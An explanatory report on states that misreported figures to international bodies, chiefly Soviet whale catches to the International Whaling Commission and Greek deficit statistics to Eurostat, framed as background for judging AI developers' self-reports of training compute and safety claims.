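# False and flawed figures reported to international bodies, and what they imply for AI reporting

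## Why international bodies rely on figures from the states they monitor

International bodies judge states largely by figures that the states themselves report. Governments tell the International Monetary Fund (IMF) how much they owe and how fast their prices rise. They report their greenhouse gas emissions to the secretariat of the UN climate convention, and their holdings of uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons. A self-report is a figure or statement from the party whose conduct it describes. Some self-reports to international bodies have been badly wrong, and some were lies. The best-documented cases concern Soviet whale catches, Greek deficits, Argentine inflation, Chinese coal consumption, the growth figures of Chinese local governments, North Korean plutonium and CFC-11, a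 banned gas that damages the ozone layer. AI developers now send self-reports to governments too, and the older cases offer some evidence on how far to trust the new reports.

### The reporting chain

International bodies usually don't measure anything themselves. Suppose a country has joined a treaty on mercury pollution and must report its emissions every year. A technician at a smelter reads an instrument in the chimney and fills in a form. The provincial environment office gathers the forms from every smelter it knows of, and the environment ministry adds up the provinces. The foreign ministry, which speaks for the state, sends the total to the treaty's secretariat, a small permanent office that serves the member states and publishes the figure in a table. These people and offices form the reporting chain, and nobody at the last two, the foreign ministry and the secretariat, has ever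 seen the chimney.

Real reporting chains often involve more offices. *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022), a study of how governments manipulate economic statistics, lists the sources for a single national figure, the balance of payments, which records a country's transactions with the rest of the world. The data come from customs, port, immigration and tourism authorities, bank and insurance regulators, the tax office, the central bank and "many more", most of which collect data for their own purposes. *Overview of corruption in the production of statistics* (Rahman, 2020) points out that corruption can enter at any stage from collection to publication. A false national figure can therefore originate outside the national government. The ministry in the mercury example could add up its forms in good faith and still submit a false total because a smelter manager had falsified one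 of them.

### Why states do their own measuring

The most common explanation is sovereignty. According to GAO's *Literature on the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (1999), a survey by the audit office of the US Congress, governments dislike giving outsiders authority over them, and some see outside monitoring as a kind of policing. Letting each state report on itself avoids this conflict. The survey also records a general belief that strict enforcement terms would result in fewer states joining a treaty and weaker obligations. The Paris climate agreement's transparency rules call for a process that is facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty, according to C2ES (2025), a US climate policy institute.

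International bodies also lack the money to collect their own figures. The eight environmental secretariats that GAO examined had between 4 and 20 staff each in 1990, and none had an annual budget above $3 million. The secretariat of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, had 18 people to deal with 112 member countries. Those numbers are old, but an office of that size could not have measured emissions around the world itself. States already employ customs officers and tax inspectors. Aragão and Linsi observe that only national governments hold the raw data needed for macroeconomic figures.

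States also keep some data secret, sometimes for legitimate reasons. The IMF's founding articles require members to supply basic economic data but let them withhold detail that would expose the affairs of particular people or companies. *The Rules of the Game* (De Las Casas, 2016), a paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, describes how IMF staff work around this when they assess a country's banks. Some authorities hand over bank data with the names removed. Others run the IMF's stress tests themselves, to the IMF's specification, or let visiting staff read the files in a reading room but not copy them.

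Most of the data the IMF uses goes beyond what its rules require, so members provide it voluntarily. De Las Casas notes that the more the IMF publishes, the less willing countries may be to share data they could lawfully withhold. An institution that depends on voluntary data has a reason to be cautious about challenging the figures it receives.

### What "review" usually means

In practice, international bodies mostly check submitted data for plausibility rather than auditing it. They look at whether a figure arrived on time, follows the agreed method, and fits with last year's figure and with others in the same submission.

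IMF staff, for instance, can assess a country's metadata, meaning its description of how it compiles its figures, but according to de Las Casas the IMF lacks the resources to analyse whether the figures are accurate. Its standard for publishing economic data covers the scope, frequency and timeliness of publication, so a country can comply fully while supplying faulty data. In May 2015 the IMF's website showed roughly 1,440 of 1,450 data categories, across all subscribing countries, as compliant. IMF staff are also supposed to compare figures with outside sources, and they grade each country's data by whether it is good enough to support policy advice. But the more thorough country assessments were expensive and happened only at a member's request, and the statistics department had suspended them by 2016.

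Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, had somewhat more power, but less than an auditor. EU governments notify it of their deficits and debts twice a year. According to a 2011 decision by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, Eurostat could respond to these notifications before 2010 by demanding an inventory of methods and sources, visiting the national statisticians, publishing a reservation about a figure, or amending a figure when it had evidence of a breach of the accounting rules. But it could examine only the statistics until a 2010 regulation gave it access to the underlying accounts of government entities. Eurostat said that until then it had depended largely on the ability, good will and cooperation of the national authorities.

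Environmental treaties have tended to give their secretariats little power to check what states report. Secretariat officials told the GAO, for its 1992 report *International Agreements Are Not Well Monitored*, that they believed they knew of the important problems but had neither the authority nor the resources to verify countries' reports. Of the eight agreements in that report, only CITES gave its secretariat specific authority to assess compliance. Independent experts now review national climate reports, though they still start from what the state itself reports. According to the GHG Management Institute, which trains people in emissions accounting, the Paris Agreement extends this review from developed countries to all countries, beginning with reports due by the end of 2024.

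### From error to falsification

Misreporting is any submission of wrong figures, whatever the cause. Some causes are much more blameworthy than others. Suppose the smelters in the mercury example actually emitted 40 tonnes last year.

- Honest error: one smelter sends its form to an office that has moved, and the ministry submits 38 tonnes without noticing the gap.
- Revision, a later official correction of a figure already published: two years on, a clerk finds the form and the ministry changes 38 to 40.
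- Creative accounting, which means choosing classifications or methods within loose rules so that the figure looks better: the treaty accepts either chimney readings or a standard estimate per tonne of ore. The ministry works out both, gets 40 and 33, and adopts the standard estimate.
- Falsification, which is misreporting by someone who knows the figure is wrong: the ministry has 40 on file and the minister's office writes 30.

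Revision fits awkwardly on this scale, because an honest office should correct its numbers. A large revision shows that the earlier figure was wrong, but not which of the other causes was responsible.

Aragão and Linsi offer a finer division, based on several hundred documents and almost a dozen interviews about Greece, Argentina and Brazil. They call falsification "outright manipulation" and distinguish two forms of creative accounting, as defined above. A government can press its statisticians to pick a convenient method from those that international manuals allow, or it can keep the method and rearrange the transactions that feed into it. France did the latter shortly before it adopted the euro. The government took over the pension liabilities of the partly privatised France Télécom in exchange for a single payment of 37.5 billion francs. It booked the payment as income at once and left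 the pensions for later years, which helped to bring the deficit just under the limit of 3 percent of GDP for joining.

Politically motivated guesstimating is hard to place on a scale of honesty. Where a statistical office is weak, nobody may know the true number. An official who presses the statisticians to guess low distorts the figure, but the statisticians may not feel that they are lying, because they have no better number to hide.

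In their three cases, Aragão and Linsi found that outright falsification was rare and a last resort, used when subtler methods had failed or were not enough. But they chose governments that had been caught, and they acknowledge that such a sample cannot show how common each type of manipulation is. Their subject also matters, because economic statistics leave a great deal of room for choice. They cite a calculation in which the value of foreign investors' stakes in unlisted Danish companies ranged from 22 to 156 percent of GDP under methods that the IMF's manual accepts. IMF directors have also agreed that a country's circumstances, including a lack of capacity, can justify a different definition of an indicator. A count of animals or a weight of metal leaves much less room for choice, so someone who wants a better number will probably have to lie sooner.

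Punishment also does not closely track the size of the distortion. Between 2012 and 2014 the Brazilian government let public banks pay for social programmes and delayed reimbursing them, which kept the spending out of the headline deficit. The deficit figure followed the accounting method in force, and the sums peaked at less than 0.8 percent of GDP. Lawyers disagreed about whether the practice was legal. The federal audit court rejected the 2014 accounts, and the affair ended in President Dilma Rousseff's impeachment in August 2016.

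### Correctness, completeness and three kinds of check

A report can mislead by being incorrect, if something the state declared is false, or incomplete, if the state left out something it should have declared. A mercury report that gives the true emissions of every smelter on the ministry's list is correct, but it is incomplete if an unlicensed smelter is missing from the list.

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection. Under its standard agreements, the IAEA has the right and the obligation to verify both (IAEA, 2013). IAEA training material ties correctness to assurance that no declared material has been diverted, and completeness to assurance that no undeclared material exists. Inspectors historically began with the correctness of a state's first report. In 1991 the agency uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that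 the agreements should serve to verify completeness as well (US Department of Energy, 2021). Verifying completeness is a much larger job, because inspectors have no list showing them where to look for undeclared material. The IAEA has conceded that it cannot do this effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state, so it needs that cooperation even from states it suspects.

One of the three basic ways to test a reported figure is a cross-check, which compares it with another figure that should agree with it. The mercury ministry's total should roughly match the amount of ore that the smelters bought, and one country's recorded exports to a neighbour should match the neighbour's recorded imports. Cross-checks take little effort, but honestly reported figures often fail them. Aragão and Linsi note that trade records disagree noticeably even between countries with capable statistical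 offices, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but is rarely enough by itself to show that a figure is false. A careful falsifier who controls both figures can also alter them to agree.

An outside measurement is an estimate made without data from the reporting party, such as one based on air samples that a neighbouring country takes downwind of the smelters. Its great advantage is that it can help show whether the reported figures are complete, because the samples also capture mercury from the unlicensed smelter. However, estimating a national total from the samples depends on a model of winds and distances, and the result may not show which smelter is responsible.

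Outside inspectors who visit a smelter can determine its emissions with far more certainty than they could from a sample taken across the border. But inspection requires the state's consent, and inspectors who see only the listed sites learn little about the others. Even the IAEA, which has inspection rights that most bodies lack, promises only credible assurance, and it states in its glossary of inspection terms that absolute assurance is not possible (IAEA, 2022).

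### Why intent is harder to prove than error

A more accurate figure is enough to prove that a reported one is wrong, but proving falsification also requires evidence of what a particular person knew when it was submitted, which an air sample cannot provide. That evidence has to come from inside the reporting chain, such as a draft containing the true figure, an instruction to change it, or a witness who was in the room. A long chain helps the guilty because each office can say that it passed on what it received. Loose methods also help them, since an official who chose the standard estimate can point to the rule that allowed it, and one who guessed low can truthfully say that nobody knew the real figure.

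International rules mostly favour the state when judging whether it could have reported more accurately. De Las Casas explains that before the IMF can proceed against a member for inaccurate data, its board must rule out that the member was unable to do better. In a paper on the same obligation, IMF staff expected such assessments to involve judgment and to give the member the benefit of any doubt.

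Where the stakes are higher, the drafters avoided this problem by writing rules that don't depend on intent. When a country has drawn an IMF loan instalment using wrong figures, the stricter lending rules apply whatever the reason for the mistake, and the board can ask for the money back or waive the breach. De Las Casas counts 44 such cases between 2000 and 2008. Similarly, under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreements, "diversion" covers the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to prove that anyone meant to build a bomb.

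### The two kinds of AI report

For AI, the two kinds of self-report at issue are training compute figures and safety claims. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A safety claim is a developer's statement about a model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour in tests or the precautions the developer has taken.

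## Soviet whale catches reported to the International Whaling Commission, 1948 to 1979

For about thirty years from 1948, the Soviet Union sent false catch figures to the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The Commission administers a convention that the Soviet Union and fourteen other nations signed in Washington in December 1946. It set catch limits, whaling seasons, closed areas and minimum lengths, and it banned killing calves, nursing mothers and any whales of certain species. Each whaling country reported the number, species, sex, length and position of its catches to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, which kept the records. No outsider checked these reports until 1972.

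### What the fleets killed and what Moscow reported

*Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales, of which 178,726, about a third, were not reported to the IWC. The estimate is based on formerly secret industry reports, the IWC's corrected database and interviews with former whalers and biologists. Totals differ slightly between papers and even within this one, whose species table adds up to 532,513 killed and 177,130 unreported. The figures below come from that table, which includes an estimate of 4,000 North Pacific sperm whales for three years in which the true records are missing.

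| Species | Antarctic, reported | Antarctic, killed | North Pacific, reported | North Pacific, killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 4,680 | 7,334 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 | 686 | 689 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 858 | 1,621 |
| Right | 4 | 3,368 | 11 | 681 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 15,445 | 14,167 |
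| All species, including others | 185,768 | 338,336 | 169,615 | 194,177 |

The Soviet Union reported one in every 18 Antarctic humpback whales it killed. *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972* (Walsh, 1999) states that Soviet whalers killed more Antarctic humpbacks between 1949 and 1972 than all other fleets combined. The Soviet Union also reported only four of the 3,368 southern right whales it killed, although international agreements had protected the species since 1935.

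The gap between the totals understates the falsification, because overreporting of some species offsets part of the underreporting of others. Species by species, the table implies that the reports left out about 190,200 whales and included about 13,100, nearly all fin and sei whales, that the fleets had not caught.

Soviet fleets probably invented fin and sei whales to account for their oil. A factory ship processed the whales its catcher boats brought in, and if the crew deleted humpbacks from the record, the ship came home with more oil than its reported catch could have produced. Fin and sei whales were usually legal to hunt, so reporting extra ones explained the surplus. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) gives this explanation, and *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, a 2013 revision of the totals for that ocean, also describes the over-reporting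 as camouflage. In a secret 1967 report, government inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet described how a protected blue whale was recorded as a fin whale, and an undersized fin whale as a legal-sized sei whale.

By 2014, Ivashchenko and Clapham were less sure, and wrote that the exact reasons for the over-reporting were not entirely clear. They also considered a suggestion by Dorsey, a historian of whaling diplomacy, that inflated returns made the catch seem to reach the season's limit early, so that the Bureau would send all the other fleets home. A quick look at the catch data suggested that the over-reporting was too small to have that effect.

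### Two sets of records

Soviet whaling fleets recorded accurate data on each whale before falsifying it. According to Ivashchenko and colleagues, every carcass had a record called a "whale passport". The catcher boat's crew wrote down the species, time and position of the kill, and scientists on the factory ship added the sex, length, stomach contents and any fetus. Daily or weekly, the government inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling then "cleaned" the data. They deleted records of protected species or changed them to legal species, and removed calves, nursing mothers and undersized animals. At the end of the season they edited the data again, leaving in a few infractions to make it look realistic.

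The edited figures went to the fisheries ministry in Moscow, which combined the fleets' returns before sending them to the Bureau. One former inspector remembered fleets sometimes sending false data directly to the Bureau, but others insisted that everything passed through the ministry. The second account seems likelier, since somebody had to keep the combined total within the quota. Ministry staff therefore took part in the falsification along with the fleets.

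Yuri Mikhalev, a biologist, joined the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet in 1964. *A Whale of a Deception* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2009) reports that he identified his first whale, a carcass in the Gulf of Aden, as a Bryde's whale and saw his senior colleague log it as a sei whale. The colleague agreed with the identification, but the KGB commissar on board had told him what to write. Bryde's whales don't live in the Antarctic, and the fleet was not supposed to be whaling anywhere else.

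### The plan

The State Planning Committee set five-year, annual and monthly performance targets for Soviet whalers. A crew that met its target earned a bonus of 25 percent of salary, and one that beat it by 20 percent earned a bonus of 60 percent. On one fleet in 1964, the average basic salary was 300 roubles a month, so these bonuses were worth 75 and 180 roubles a month. Captains who fell short risked demotion, and the fleets did not rehire poorly rated workers.

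The main target was gross output, the weight of the whales caught, which crews calculated from a table of lengths. A whale that had rotted before it reached the factory ship still counted. Crews sometimes measured such a carcass and then threw it back into the sea.

When a fleet exceeded its target, planners then raised the next one. In 1961–62 they asked the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet for 128,500 tons, and it delivered 141,939. The next season they asked for 138,150 tons, slightly less than the fleet had just produced, and it delivered 153,985. Ivashchenko and colleagues found that the method of setting targets varied and that some increases had no obvious connection with the previous catch. In *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), Berzin, who ran the marine mammal laboratory in Vladivostok, describes a harsher rule, under which each target was the previous year's production plus an increase.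 He also recalls that scientists' warnings about declining stocks went into reports stamped "secret", which probably few officials read.

By the mid-1960s the North Pacific fleets could not meet their targets legally. Inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* reported that 4,391 of its 6,006 catches in 1966, or 73 percent, broke the rules, and that the fleet still missed its target.

The inspectors were not independent enough to stop this. The convention required one on every factory ship, but the ministry that ran the whaling also appointed and paid them, and they received the same bonuses as the crew. In their 1967 report, the inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* described their main task as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing violations, although these aims conflicted. Fines were rare and small. One inspector's report from 1968 lists 869 illegal catches and 91 fines, which totalled 1,540 roubles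 among 21 people.

Some inspectors tried to enforce the rules. Ivashchenko and Clapham quote the *Dalniy Vostok* inspectors' report for 1968, when the fleet could find almost nothing but undersized sperm whales and the inspectors forbade it to hunt them. After repeated queries, Moscow suggested in a coded telegram that the inspectors work with the captains to secure "unconditional fulfillment" of the plan, and the fleet began killing undersized whales on a large scale. Later, a telegram from a senior official calling the illegal catches unacceptable arrived together with one from two other officials proposing to add 12,000 tons to the target. The inspectors acted on the first and issued strict warnings, and for three days the fleet caught nothing. Then the ministry sent new instructions, and the inspectors joined the effort to meet the plan.

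Mikhalev and some fellow biologists eventually took their objections to the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov. As Mikhalev remembers it, Ishkov offered to stop the whaling the next day if they could tell him what would replace it in the Five-Year Plan. When Mikhalev said no whales would be left for their grandchildren, Ishkov answered that the grandchildren could not remove him from his job.

The true logs, the edited returns and the telegrams all come from inside the reporting chain, and they show that the people who submitted the false figures had the correct ones. This establishes that the misreporting was deliberate, which is usually hard to prove.

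### The 1962–63 season in Blue Whale Units

The Commission limited the Antarctic catch in Blue Whale Units, which were based on oil yield. One unit was one blue whale, or the number of smaller whales thought to yield the same amount of oil: two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Sperm whales did not count toward the limit. A fleet with 100 units could take 100 blue whales, 250 humpbacks or any equivalent mixture, so the limit gave no extra protection to the species closest to collapse.

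The convention forbade the Commission to divide the limit among countries, so the five nations whaling in the Antarctic negotiated shares among themselves. The Soviet Union got 20 percent, or 3,000 of the 15,000 units. In 1962–63 its fleets actually took 4,353 of the 12,844 units caught by all nations, or almost 34 percent. The share exceeded 20 percent partly because the total catch fell short of the limit. Had the Soviet fleets stopped at 3,000 units, they would still have taken about 26 percent of that season's catch. The excess of 1,353 units, equivalent to nearly 3,400 humpbacks, is therefore a better measure of the cheating.

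The excess grew as the limits fell. In 1968–69 the Soviet quota was less than 1,000 units, but three Soviet fleets took 2,674 units, plus 5,441 sperm whales.

### Warning signs

Other whalers suspected the Soviet Union of cheating by the early 1950s. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that Dorsey found frequent talk of it, mostly because other crews had seen Soviet boats hunting out of season. The prominent British whaler H. K. Salvesen tried to organise a boycott of the Commission's meeting in Moscow. Soviet under-reporting was still fairly small then, so some of the suspicion may have been plain distrust of the Soviet Union.

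The expansion of the fleet was better evidence of false reporting. Between 1959 and 1961 the Soviet Union went from one Antarctic factory ship to four, while accepting a fixed fifth of the catch, which two fleets could easily have taken. By 1965–66 the limit for all countries was down to 4,500 units, which left 900 units for four fleets. An innocent explanation was that a state-run industry did not need to make money. The whaling historians Tønnessen and Johnsen later calculated, using the false catch figures, that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it would have.

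In the early 1960s the Commission asked three scientists, Sidney Holt, Doug Chapman and Kay Radway Allen, for an independent assessment of the Antarctic stocks, and they found that the Soviet data made no sense. This Committee of Three looked at catch per unit of effort, roughly how many whales a fleet kills for a given amount of hunting, which falls as whales become scarce. Every other nation's figures showed a steady decline in this measure and in the average length of the whales. The Soviet figures were, in Holt's words, "all over the place". A Soviet fleet captain, Alexei Solyanik, told Holt that the committee should not waste too much time on them.

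The committee left most of the Soviet catch and effort data out of its analysis. That was a sensible way to estimate how many whales remained, and the committee's work led to much lower catch limits. But by leaving the data out, the scientists treated the clearest statistical sign of falsification as a problem of data quality, which they could solve without accusing anyone.

Scientists from several countries studied whale movements by firing numbered steel tags into live whales, and whalers returned the tags they found during butchering. In 1962 Soviet fleets returned tags 15898 and 21815, reporting that one came from a sperm whale and the other from a fin whale, but the Commission's records showed that both had been fired into humpbacks. The tags were a check that the Soviet ministry did not control, because someone else had already recorded the species. Some people attributed the mismatch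 to copying errors, which was not absurd for two tags.

But the humpbacks were disappearing. Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 of them south of Australia and New Zealand in the 1959–60 and 1960–61 seasons, and shore stations in both countries closed for lack of whales. In 1963 the Commission "took note" of a very sharp rise in humpback mortality in those waters. Two years later Graeme Chittleborough, the leading authority on the species, published estimates of the death rate that were far too high for the known catches to explain. He concluded that somebody was taking large numbers illegally, and he cited the two tags without naming the country. Together, the death rates and the tags were strong evidence, but Clapham and Ivashchenko report that nobody at the Commission pursued it.

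The Commission had no procedure for one country to report another's infractions. Each country reported its own, and whaling nations resisted any rule that would change this. In 1965 the Commission recorded "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the minimum size for sperm whales on a large scale, but it did not name the countries responsible.

Fear of losing the Soviet Union probably mattered as much. The convention let any member opt out of a decision by objecting within 90 days, and members could leave, as Norway and the Netherlands did for a time around 1960 during the quarrel over shares. At meetings in Norway that year, whaling companies and officials charged that the Soviet Union voted for strict limits because it did not intend to keep them and wanted them to bind only its competitors. They did not repeat this at the Commission, since an open accusation might have driven the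 Soviet Union out and ended any chance of an agreement. Their silence preserved limits that the largest violator was ignoring, but few if any of them knew the scale of the violations, and a Soviet fleet outside the convention would have looked worse to them than one that cheated a little.

### The International Observer Scheme

In 1954 or 1955 (the two main accounts differ), Norway proposed putting foreign observers on every factory ship as a remedy. The scheme came into force in 1972.

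Soviet delegates raised a new objection at each stage. At first they declined to discuss observers while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention. After both countries had returned, the delegates said no useful discussion was possible until all five governments had ratified the agreement on catch shares. Ishkov, who was also the Soviet commissioner, wanted observers for Soviet ships to come only from communist countries. When the Commission agreed on draft rules in 1963, the Soviet Union demanded that the shares be revised first. Japan, which had bought other nations' fleets to acquire their quotas, would not discuss shares until the observer rules were settled. The agreement expired after the 1965–66 season, before any observer had gone to sea. The members spent several more years on a replacement and accepted it in 1971.

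In a secret report on the 1961–62 season, Soviet fleet scientists cited a figure from a meeting in Moscow that 60 percent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken against the rules. They wrote that with foreign inspectors aboard, the fleets would catch no humpbacks.

Under the final arrangement, Japanese observers sailed with Soviet fleets and Soviet observers with Japanese ones. The two countries were by then the main whaling powers left, and they had usually voted together against stricter limits. Japan was also buying Soviet whale meat. According to Ivashchenko and colleagues, the observers on Soviet ships came from the Japanese whaling industry, and some ignored violations. Officers invited others to a cabin for food and a lot of vodka while the crew processed an illegal whale. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports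 that butchering took about half an hour, and that a catcher boat could radio ahead to give the crew time to distract the observer.

*New data on Soviet blue whale catches in the eastern North Pacific* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell) documents 17 unreported blue whales from July to September 1972, the first year of the observer scheme. Mikhalev later noticed an unnatural distribution in the whale lengths recorded by the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* and showed that it had kept falsifying its minke catches, for instance by killing three small whales and recording two larger ones. These numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands in earlier years, and large-scale illegal whaling stopped when the observers arrived. Depleted stocks and tighter quotas must have contributed, but having observers seems to have been much better than having none, even though they had a conflict of interest and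 drank too much vodka.

### How the true figures came out

The disclosure began in 1992, when Peter Best, a South African biologist, complained to an American colleague, Robert Brownell, that he had too few fetuses to publish a study of pregnancy in southern right whales. Brownell mentioned this to Alexei Yablokov, a whale biologist who was advising President Boris Yeltsin, and Yablokov offered data on several hundred fetuses, more than anyone could have collected legally. In November 1993 (December in one account), Yablokov told a conference of marine mammal scientists in Galveston, Texas, that the Soviet Union had run a vast illegal whaling campaign. He published the admission in *Nature* the following year.

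Correcting the figures depended on people who had broken the rules by keeping the original records. Fleets were supposed to destroy the whale passports within months, once the scientists had written their reports. Dmitriy Tormosov, a biologist who also worked as an inspector for a time, secretly kept more than 57,000 of them from the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* fleet, a complete 15-year record. He thought burning original data was an unacceptable waste. Berzin, Mikhalev and others supplied more. The editors of Berzin's memoir write that former promoters of the illegal whaling destroyed much of what remained. Researchers later found production, scientific and inspection reports for the North Pacific in a state archive in Vladivostok.

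These internal records have flaws. For 1968, the scientists and the inspector on the *Vladivostok* fleet listed protected bowhead whales, while the fleet's production report, also secret, listed extra fin and sei whales instead. But biologists who served on the ships have vouched for the data, and the IWC now uses them as its official record.

### Japanese sperm whales

Researchers have also used the Soviet records to check other countries' reports. Before 1972 no whaler could legally kill a sperm whale shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, compared Tormosov's records with the lengths that Japan reported from the Southern Hemisphere between 1960 and 1971. The Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, of which 153, or 2.8 percent, were of legal size. Japan reported 5,799 females and gave a legal length for 5,686 of them,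 or 98.1 percent, though the paper's summary gives 98.5. Japan also reported that 88.5 percent of all its females were between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long. Statistical tests for manipulation are designed to detect this kind of clustering just above a legal threshold.

The difference is hard to explain without misreporting. The two countries hunted females at similar latitudes, and Soviet crews had good reason to look for large whales because the plan rewarded weight. If they exaggerated lengths in their internal records to gain tonnage, the true share of legal females was even lower than 2.8 percent. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) gives a more striking comparison from the North Pacific, where two Japanese fleets and the Soviet *Slava* fleet worked the same waters in August 1969. Japan reported 454 legal-sized females out of 461, while the *Slava* took eight out of 250.

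After observers arrived, the share of Japan's Southern Hemisphere females at or above 11.6 metres fell to 9.1 percent. The observers may not explain the whole drop, because the Commission cut the minimum length to 9.2 metres in the same year, so whalers no longer needed to overstate the length of a 10-metre female. Either way, the earlier lengths are not credible. Unlike in the Soviet case, nobody has produced true records from Japan's factory fleets. Retired staff and biologists did preserve true records from Japan's coastal stations, which also falsified their catches. Toshio Kasuya, a Japanese biologist who worked on the factory ships, believes that the crews altered lengths but probably not numbers or sex.

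The Commission had lowered the minimum length because of false Soviet reports. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets were killing mainly undersized females. Scientists on two of the fleets wrote in 1967 that females made up as much as 95 percent of some groups in the main hunting areas, and that 72 percent of one fleet's catch and 86 percent of the other's were undersized. The returns to the Bureau listed many of these animals as large males, which fitted the amount of oil better. It therefore looked to the Commission as though whalers were taking too many males. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, the Commission lowered the limit to shift hunting towards females, which Soviet whalers had already severely depleted.

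## Greece's deficit statistics and the European Union, 2004 to the present

In 2004 and 2009, Greece raised a deficit figure by more than 2.5% of GDP within months of reporting it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had publicly questioned Greek figures for years, whereas members of the whaling commission had mostly kept their suspicions to themselves. Eurostat sent more missions to Greece than to any other member state, yet in April 2009 it validated a deficit figure that was far too low.

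### The 3 percent limit

The EU treaties require member states to avoid excessive deficits, and a protocol sets limits of 3 percent of GDP for the deficit and 60 percent for the debt. The deficit is the net borrowing of all of government in a year, including municipalities and social security funds, so a surplus in the pension funds offsets overspending by a ministry. A country had to get its deficit under the limit to adopt the euro, and a euro member that stays above it can in principle be fined.

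The twice-yearly notifications cover the previous four years and include a forecast for the current year. Eurostat is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It checks the past figures against the EU's accounting rules and publishes them, but nobody at the Commission checks the forecasts.

During both Greek episodes, Eurostat could publish a reservation about a figure or amend it, and could sometimes read the contract behind a transaction. But it had no audit powers, as it stressed in its report on the first episode (Eurostat 2004), so it could not trace a total back through the ledgers of a ministry or a hospital.

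### The 2003 deficit

In March 2004 Greece reported a deficit of 1.7 percent of GDP for 2003. Eurostat published the figure with a reservation, mainly because it doubted the reported surplus of the social security funds. A new government took office that month and ordered an audit of the public finances. The 2003 figure was raised to 3.2 percent in May, above the EU's 3 percent limit, and to 4.6 percent in September. The reported deficits for 2000 to 2002 also rose. The table shows how much each correction added, in percent of GDP (rounding leaves some columns off by 0.1).

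| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit reported in March 2004 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Military equipment | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Social security surplus | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Tax revenue | – | – | – | 0.9 |
| Payments from the EU | – | – | – | 0.3 |
| Payment from the postal savings bank | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| Interest | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deficit reported in September 2004 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

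Under the accounting rules, a government records a fighter jet as spending when the jet arrives. Any earlier payment counts as an advance to the manufacturer, which does not affect the deficit. If statisticians can't find out the delivery dates, they may record the payments instead, and over several years both methods should give the same total. Greek statisticians used the delivery method without knowing about most of the deliveries, so most of the weapons that Greece bought with borrowed money between 1997 and 2003 never appeared as spending in the deficit figures.

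Eurostat had been asking about military spending since at least 1994. In 1996 Greek officials admitted that the armed forces kept important data secret from the people who compiled the deficit figures. In October 2002 they said that the statistics service and the finance ministry now had full information on deliveries, and Eurostat considered the matter closed. But in April 2004 the statistics service wrote, in reply to a questionnaire Eurostat had sent to all member states, that the information was confidential. By September Greek officials had conceded that neither office had received any of this information since 1997. The 2002 assurance was therefore false, though the officials who gave it may have believed it.

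Some of the other figures that were later corrected look more like wishful guesses. The social security surplus rested on an old survey and what Eurostat called fragile assumptions. Until 2003 the Greek authorities counted taxes when they assessed them and subtracted an unrealistically low percentage for those they did not expect to collect.

The new government had a reason to be thorough, since anything it added to these deficits counted against its predecessor. It also chose to record weapons when they were paid for rather than when they were delivered, which added the cost of equipment still on order to the deficits of years when its opponents were in power. But it had no delivery data, and most other member states also relied on payments.

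In November 2004 Eurostat and the Greek authorities agreed on new figures going back to 1997. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) counts eleven separate issues in the misreporting before 2004. The 1997 deficit was revised from 4.0 to 6.6 percent of GDP, the 1998 deficit from 2.5 to 4.3 and the 1999 deficit from 1.8 to 3.4. Greece had adopted the euro in 2001 based on its 1999 figures, and the corrected deficit for that year was over the limit for joining. The two largest corrections to the 1999 deficit were 0.9 points for weapons and 0.7 points for money that the state had put into its own companies, and neither alone would have pushed it over the limit.

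### The powers the Council refused in 2005

After the revisions, the Council of member states' ministers asked for stronger monitoring of the data. In 2005 the Commission proposed that Eurostat routinely make in-depth visits to every member state, and that governments have a general duty to promptly provide any information Eurostat needed to judge the data. The Commission later wrote that together these would have amounted to "audit-like" powers.

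The ministers, whose own countries' figures Eurostat would be checking, passed a weaker regulation. It allowed the more intensive "methodological" visits only where Eurostat had identified substantial risks or problems, and it dropped the general duty to hand over information. It also barred visits from going "beyond the purely statistical domain" and required Eurostat to deal with the offices responsible for deficit reporting. A government could use that wording to keep Eurostat away from everyone else.

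The ministers had also asked for minimum standards of independence for national statistical offices. In 2005 the discussion shifted to the independence of Eurostat. It led to a self-regulatory code of practice and an advisory board to monitor compliance, but the board started work only in March 2009.

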